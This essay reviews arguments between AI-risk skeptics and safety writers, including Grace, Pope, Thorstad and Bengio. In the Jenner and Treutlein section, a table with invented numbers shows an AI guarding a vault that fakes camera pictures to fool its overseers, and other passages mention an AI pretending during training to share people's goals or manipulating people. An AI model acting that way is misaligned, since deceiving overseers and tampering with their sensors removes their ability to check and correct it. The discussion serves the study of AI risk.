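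In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein (2022) answered Grace section by section, though they did not take up each of her doubts about whether AI systems could overpower people. They asked only whether a system reliably achieves some objective, not whether it is a utility maximizer. They agreed with Grace that the system can be harmless if the objective is to drive a car across town. But if the objective is something humanity as a whole currently can't do, they argued, then a system that reliably does it must have found a new route, "almost tautologically". They thought most such routes would include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people.

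They expected people to keep choosing harder objectives, partly because of competition. Grace had mentioned an AI system that tries to win an election for the Democrats. Placing advertisements well might be enough at first, but once the Republicans have an equally good system, the Democrats need one that can beat it.

This reply is strong because it doesn't depend on what goes on inside the machine. Its weak point is the claim about what most new routes contain. AlphaFold found a new route to predicting the shapes of proteins without manipulating anyone. Jenner and Treutlein could answer that AlphaFold only makes predictions, while people do the rest. Their argument would then depend largely on how many of the hard things people want require a machine that acts for itself, which is close to Grace's original question.

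They also conceded that people would probably not build a system they knew would be disastrous. Their argument therefore holds only if testing fails, either because nobody notices that things are going wrong or because a method that has worked for years suddenly stops working. They said this point could change the conclusion.

### Noses, faces and faked cameras

Grace doubted that the goals would have to be perfect even if companies built maximizers anyway. People disagree about what is good, even after long reflection, and most would not consider a future run on somebody else's values equivalent to extinction. An AI system trained on human examples might have values within the range of human disagreement.

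Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile. If you leave out a single component, such as our dislike of boredom, the best possible future might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace compared this to saying that faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks terrible. Programs that learn to draw faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. She thought leaving out boredom was the kind of mistake people make when writing down human values from memory, which may have seemed closer to the plan for AI in 2009.

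Nate Soares answered briefly on Twitter, asking to be woken when the "maximally-facelike image" looked human. Searching for the image that a face detector scores highest produces something bizarre. His point was that a program can produce typical faces without having a reliable idea of what makes something a face. Soares thanked Grace for saying something that might be "locally unpopular" and apologized that he probably wouldn't manage more than a tweet.

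Other readers argued about his reply at length. One pointed out that the most probable face in an image generator is a perfectly normal one, and posted an example. Another said that an ambitious AI system would be more like someone trying to write a really good essay, who has no interest in the most typical one. A third doubted that agents work this way, arguing that a man who wants a good marriage is not searching for whatever would most strongly trigger his idea of one.

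Jenner and Treutlein made the point about errors precise. Let *U* be the true value of each outcome and *U′* the value that the AI system has learned. Suppose the two never differ by more than a small amount ε. Call the truly best outcome *s\** and the system's favorite *s′*. Then

U(s′) ≥ U′(s′) − ε ≥ U′(s\*) − ε ≥ U(s\*) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle one holds because the system rates *s′* at least as highly as *s\**. The system's choice is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one, so Grace is right about errors of this kind. Jenner and Treutlein were worried about a learned value that is almost exactly right in ordinary cases but very wrong in a few.

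Their example was an AI system that tampers with all the sensors people use to check on it. The table applies this example to a system guarding a vault, using invented numbers.

| Outcome | True value | Learned value, never off by more than 5 | Learned value, exact unless people are fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system guards the vault very well | 90 | 86 | 90 |
| The system guards the vault fairly well | 88 | 91 | 88 |
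| Thieves empty the vault while the system fakes the camera pictures | −100 | −97 | 100 |

With the values in the third column, the system picks the second outcome and loses 2 points. With the values in the last column, it fakes the pictures and loses 190 points. Training could easily produce the values in the last column, because people reward what looks good to them and the faked pictures look perfect.

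This seems to me the point where Grace's analogy breaks down, because a missing nose is visible to anyone who looks at the picture. 

Faked camera pictures are designed to go undetected. Grace had acknowledged a similar possibility, that a system might only pretend during training to share people's goals. She agreed that such a system's real goals could be almost anything, but did not think training was certain to produce one.

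Grace concluded that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she couldn't see how anyone would find it overwhelmingly likely. One commenter, who put the risk at 80%, suggested turning her descriptions of how things might go well into a list of obstacles. In *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, another reader, who found all three of her claims likely, worked through the objections to see whether any should change the overall assessment. A LessWrong moderator gave Grace's post a prominent place despite disagreeing with most of it. Her list also seems to have encouraged other doubters, including a commenter who published a post they had held back for three months, about why people with different values don't generally want to kill each other. AI Impacts later built a reference list of arguments for AI risk with counterarguments beside each one.

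### Pope and the lesson of evolution

In early 2023, Yudkowsky said on the Bankless podcast that AI was nearly certain to end humanity. Quintin Pope, who called himself an "alignment insider" and put the chance of doom at about 5%, objected to the interview claim by claim in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He had noticed that optimists rarely answered pessimists' specific arguments, and he borrowed an explanation from the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson argued that small groups with surprising beliefs develop their own language, which outsiders don't bother to learn, so the outsiders' objections stay general.

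Pope mainly criticized an analogy with evolution. Evolution selected humans only for leaving descendants, yet people use contraception and eat ice cream. Yudkowsky takes this as a warning that training an AI system toward a goal doesn't give the system that goal.

Pope replied that evolution could shape what people want only indirectly, through genes that affect how their brains learn and what their brains find rewarding. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have made them value it. He compared this to steering a plane to a particular airport when all you can change is the shape of its body at takeoff. Engineers who train a neural network, he argued, adjust the network itself, and its training data is full of human ideas about right and wrong.

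He explained the ice cream the same way. People come to love it because they eat it and their brains reward them, so the lesson for engineers is not to reward an AI system for bad actions. He admitted that this isn't easy, since engineers often use reward functions they don't fully understand. A critic could say that this is the whole problem, since in the case of the faked cameras people reward a bad action without knowing it.

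Yudkowsky first responded "This is kinda long" and asked for the strongest point. Several LessWrong readers were angry. One said that people constantly complain that critics won't engage, and that Pope had engaged in detail. Another, who had donated to Yudkowsky's institute, slightly lowered their probability of doom because of his reply. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that he had already debated Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and other informed critics at length and couldn't answer everybody. Yudkowsky also objected that Pope should have chosen one of his written arguments instead of an unrehearsed podcast. Pope had done that seven months earlier in a post about the same analogy, but that post had received less than 5% as many comments as the new one got in a day.

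The short exchange changed neither man's position on the main question, but it did clarify Yudkowsky's remark that current AI systems don't improve themselves. Pope had disputed the remark, and Yudkowsky explained that he had only meant that GPT-4 doesn't get smarter each time somebody runs it. Pope added the correction to his post, along with his reasons for thinking the argument was still wrong.

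Zvi Mowshowitz wrote one of the longer replies, *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. It answered a separate essay in which Pope had said that evolution provides no evidence at all about a sudden leap in AI abilities. Mowshowitz argued that knowing how one development in human history worked doesn't make it irrelevant, and that the same standard would rule out nearly every argument from comparable cases. This is a fair objection to "no evidence", but Pope could claim "little evidence" instead and keep most of his case.

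Pope and Nora Belrose later put the risk of extinction from AI at about 1% in an essay called "AI is easy to control". Steven Byrnes, who had given LeCun's design similar attention, was much more pessimistic. But in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, he welcomed their "substantive and productive discourse" and contrasted it with the "drivel" he saw on both sides. Sam Marks, another safety researcher, commented with a list of points on which he agreed and disagreed. Pope and Belrose had called AI systems "white boxes" because engineers can inspect every number inside them. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, admittedly written after only a skim of the essay, replied that having the numbers is very different from understanding them.

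### Thorstad on runaway growth

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that an intelligence explosion will quickly make AI systems orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that defenders of the hypothesis assume a rate of growth for which they have given too little evidence. He focuses on what he considers the leading philosophical defenses, by David Chalmers in 2010 and Bostrom in 2014.

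The pace of AI self-improvement depends heavily on how much harder each step is than the last. Suppose each AI system designs its successor, each successor is twice as good at research, and the first step takes 12 months. If every step is equally hard, the second takes 6 months, the third takes 3, and infinitely many steps fit within 24 months. If each step is twice as hard as the one before, every step takes 12 months and there is no explosion. If each is three times as hard, the steps take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down. Knowing that a machine can improve itself isn't enough to tell which case is right.

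Thorstad recalls the skeptical 2009 AAAI panel that Yampolskiy cited as an example of denial, and suggests that problems with better evidence, such as bias, transparency and distorted labor markets, may deserve the attention instead.

Thorstad's paper first appeared at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research center with close ties to effective altruism, and later in the journal *Philosophical Studies*. Riley Harris explained it for effective altruists in *Summary*. Another summary described Thorstad's view that the case for the hypothesis is surprisingly thin, and referred readers to his blog. In one discussion, a reader said it would matter a great deal if the energy needed for computing were growing faster than computing itself, but thought this was false. Someone replied by recommending articles on chips and heat, and asked whether anyone really doubted that superintelligence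 would need a lot of energy.

A LessWrong reader gave the best answer to the paper's conclusion about risk, writing that an AI system doesn't have to improve itself explosively to be dangerous. It only has to be capable enough for instrumental convergence to matter. This seems logically right, but it leaves out the speed that made the classic story so frightening. With slower growth, people would have more time to notice a problem and respond, which is roughly what Garfinkel said.

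Thorstad regards this kind of answer as a retreat. In an October 2025 interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he complained that people keep backing down to weaker versions of the hypothesis when challenged. That can be evasion, but it can also be a reasonable response to losing an argument if the defender admits that the stronger version failed and lowers the estimate of risk accordingly, as Garfinkel's listener did. The program's host, who works on AI safety, introduced Thorstad as "incredibly rigorous".

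### Bengio's answers to the skeptics

After a year of debates, many of them with his friend LeCun, Yoshua Bengio published *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (Bengio, 2024), which answers skeptical arguments one at a time. According to an abstract of the essay, these include the claims that human-level AI is impossible or far off, that it will be benevolent, and that existing laws and companies' self-regulation will be enough. The abstract also lists the claims that treaties are impractical, that open-source systems are the solution, that competition between countries leaves no time for caution, and that worrying about extinction distracts from human rights or amounts to Pascal's Wager.

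Bengio's list covers many of the objections in Yampolskiy's catalogue, but he organizes them by what people claim and uses no heading like "Biased". Several of the objections are recognizably LeCun's, and the last is the one Etzioni made in 2020.

Bengio wrote the questions in his earlier *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* from the point of view of someone who thinks nobody should worry about dangerous AI. He suggested polling experts on the probability of each step in the argument before and after they read the discussion, to find out whether the arguments persuade people.

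In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio said that he had already read books about AI safety and talked to people about it, but had not taken it seriously. ChatGPT showed him that progress was faster than he had expected, and he then thought about whether his children and grandchild would have a life in 10 or 20 years. Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, knew the arguments for years without accepting them, so a skeptic who still rejects them isn't necessarily ignorant. LeCun saw the same progress and has become more confident that the risk is low.

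### The reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares published a book in September 2025 that gave critics a single text to respond to. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* opens by saying that the only question worth asking about such a book is whether its central claim is correct.

A review on a forum popular with effective altruists complained that the book offered parables where it needed arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares relied mainly on an analogy with evolution to show that an AI system would end up with strange goals, and the reviewer thought they had mostly not addressed how AI training differs from evolution. Pope had made the same objection two years earlier. The reviewer, who had criticized Yudkowsky before, said that the book and his interviews had somewhat improved their opinion of him.

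One critic, a self-described "rosy optimist", put the odds that AI would kill everyone or take control of the world from humans at one in fifty. A defender of the book called this admission a "true gift" that more opponents should offer, then criticized the review. The two disagreed widely about the probability, but both wanted much more work on preventing such a catastrophe.

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate work, were less conciliatory. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote that they wanted to engage with people who say their company will destroy the world, but that "there is no standard argument to respond to". They chose to respond to the book because it came closest to a canonical case. Their main complaint was that it offers almost no empirical evidence.

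These critics have a financial interest in people not being afraid of AI, as LeCun did at Meta, but they are right that there is no standard argument for AI risk. Garfinkel criticized the classic version. Grace had to put together her own version from "countless conversations", and Jenner and Treutlein replied partly by changing it. Safety writers who say that critics haven't engaged with the argument should specify which version they mean.

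Readers disagreed about the demand for evidence. One accused the three of dismissing the book's arguments merely because they were not empirical. Another, who had not read the book but had listened to Yudkowsky and Soares on podcasts, agreed that they should talk more about evidence. Nobody can run an experiment on a superintelligent system, so some of the case has to rest on reasoning, but experiments on current systems can test parts of it, such as whether training produces goals that nobody intended. Yudkowsky and Soares answer many objections in the book's online supplement, which includes a section on LeCun's plan, and they still hold their conclusion.

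### Insiders and outsiders

Garfinkel, Grace and Pope all belonged to the community they criticized. They used its vocabulary, and their colleagues already knew they took the subject seriously. Janis listed pressure on a group's own dissenters and stereotyping of outsiders as separate symptoms of groupthink, so the kindness shown to Grace is mainly evidence against pressure on dissenters. Testing for stereotyping would require comparing her treatment with that of outside critics.

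Yampolskiy thought Maciej Cegłowski's arguments too weak to describe, but MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, replied to them. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) paraphrases 22 of his criticisms and answers each one. Half concern the argument about superintelligence itself, and half concern how its believers look from outside, including the suggestion that they resemble cranks. MIRI replied that appearances are useful only until you have heard the arguments, after which you can judge those instead. By the same rule, safety writers should ignore whether a critic is a web developer.

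| Critic | Position | Replies | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel | Researcher at Bostrom's institute | 80 minutes of video, and a long question thread | Admiring |
| Grace | Head of AI Impacts | Section-by-section essay, and a tweet from Soares | Grateful |
| Pope | Alignment researcher | A few lines from Yudkowsky, and essays by others | Brusque from Yudkowsky, mostly respectful from others |
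| Thorstad | Philosopher, formerly close to effective altruism | Summaries, comments and an interview | Polite |
| Ceglowski | Web developer | Answers to 22 criticisms | Serious |
| Chollet | AI researcher | Yudkowsky's passage-by-passage reply | Courteous |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Computer scientists | Long essay, debates and a joint article | Mocking in places, friendly overall |
| LeCun | AI researcher | Byrnes's long critique, and Mowshowitz's promise to stop covering him | From friendly to hostile |

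A critic's chances of getting a serious reply seem to depend more on whether the criticism is long and specific enough to answer than on whether the critic is an insider. Yudkowsky wrote thousands of words to Chollet, an outsider, and a few sentences to Pope, an insider. Ceglowski, Chollet, and Narayanan and Kapoor all published detailed cases, while Etzioni published a short article about a one-question survey and got a short article in reply.

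Insiders are more likely to write such criticisms, for the reason Hanson gave. Outsiders have published few systematic critiques in academic journals, and many of their objections appear in interviews or newspaper columns. A safety writer who replies mostly to insiders may therefore just be replying to the most detailed critics. But even Thorstad's careful paper drew mostly summaries and comments, and Yampolskiy wrote as if no informed skeptic existed after Ben Goertzel had published a detailed answer to Bostrom in 2015.

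The replies differ more in tone than in length. Nobody accused Grace of arguing in bad faith, while Alexander's team thanked Narayanan and Kapoor for "putting so much effort into engaging with us" but also made fun of them. The two groups sometimes made the same objection. Grace argued that the case for AI risk "proves too much", because it would also show that corporations will destroy the world. LeCun also compared AI systems to corporations in his 2023 argument with Yudkowsky.

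Jenner and Treutlein told Grace that a corporation consists of relatively few people, who coordinate badly and can't scale up as far as an AI system could. Yudkowsky later told LeCun much the same thing. Grace's exchange stayed on the subject, while LeCun's became personal. LeCun had a large part in that, but Twitter is also a worse place for an argument than an essay with comments below it.

Insiders also share assumptions that outsiders reject. Jenner and Treutlein assumed that people can build AI systems powerful enough to disempower humanity, because Grace had not disputed it, though they noted that "many AI x-risk skeptics will disagree." The discussion therefore left out what Marcus and Chollet see as the main question, since they doubt that current methods will lead to such systems.
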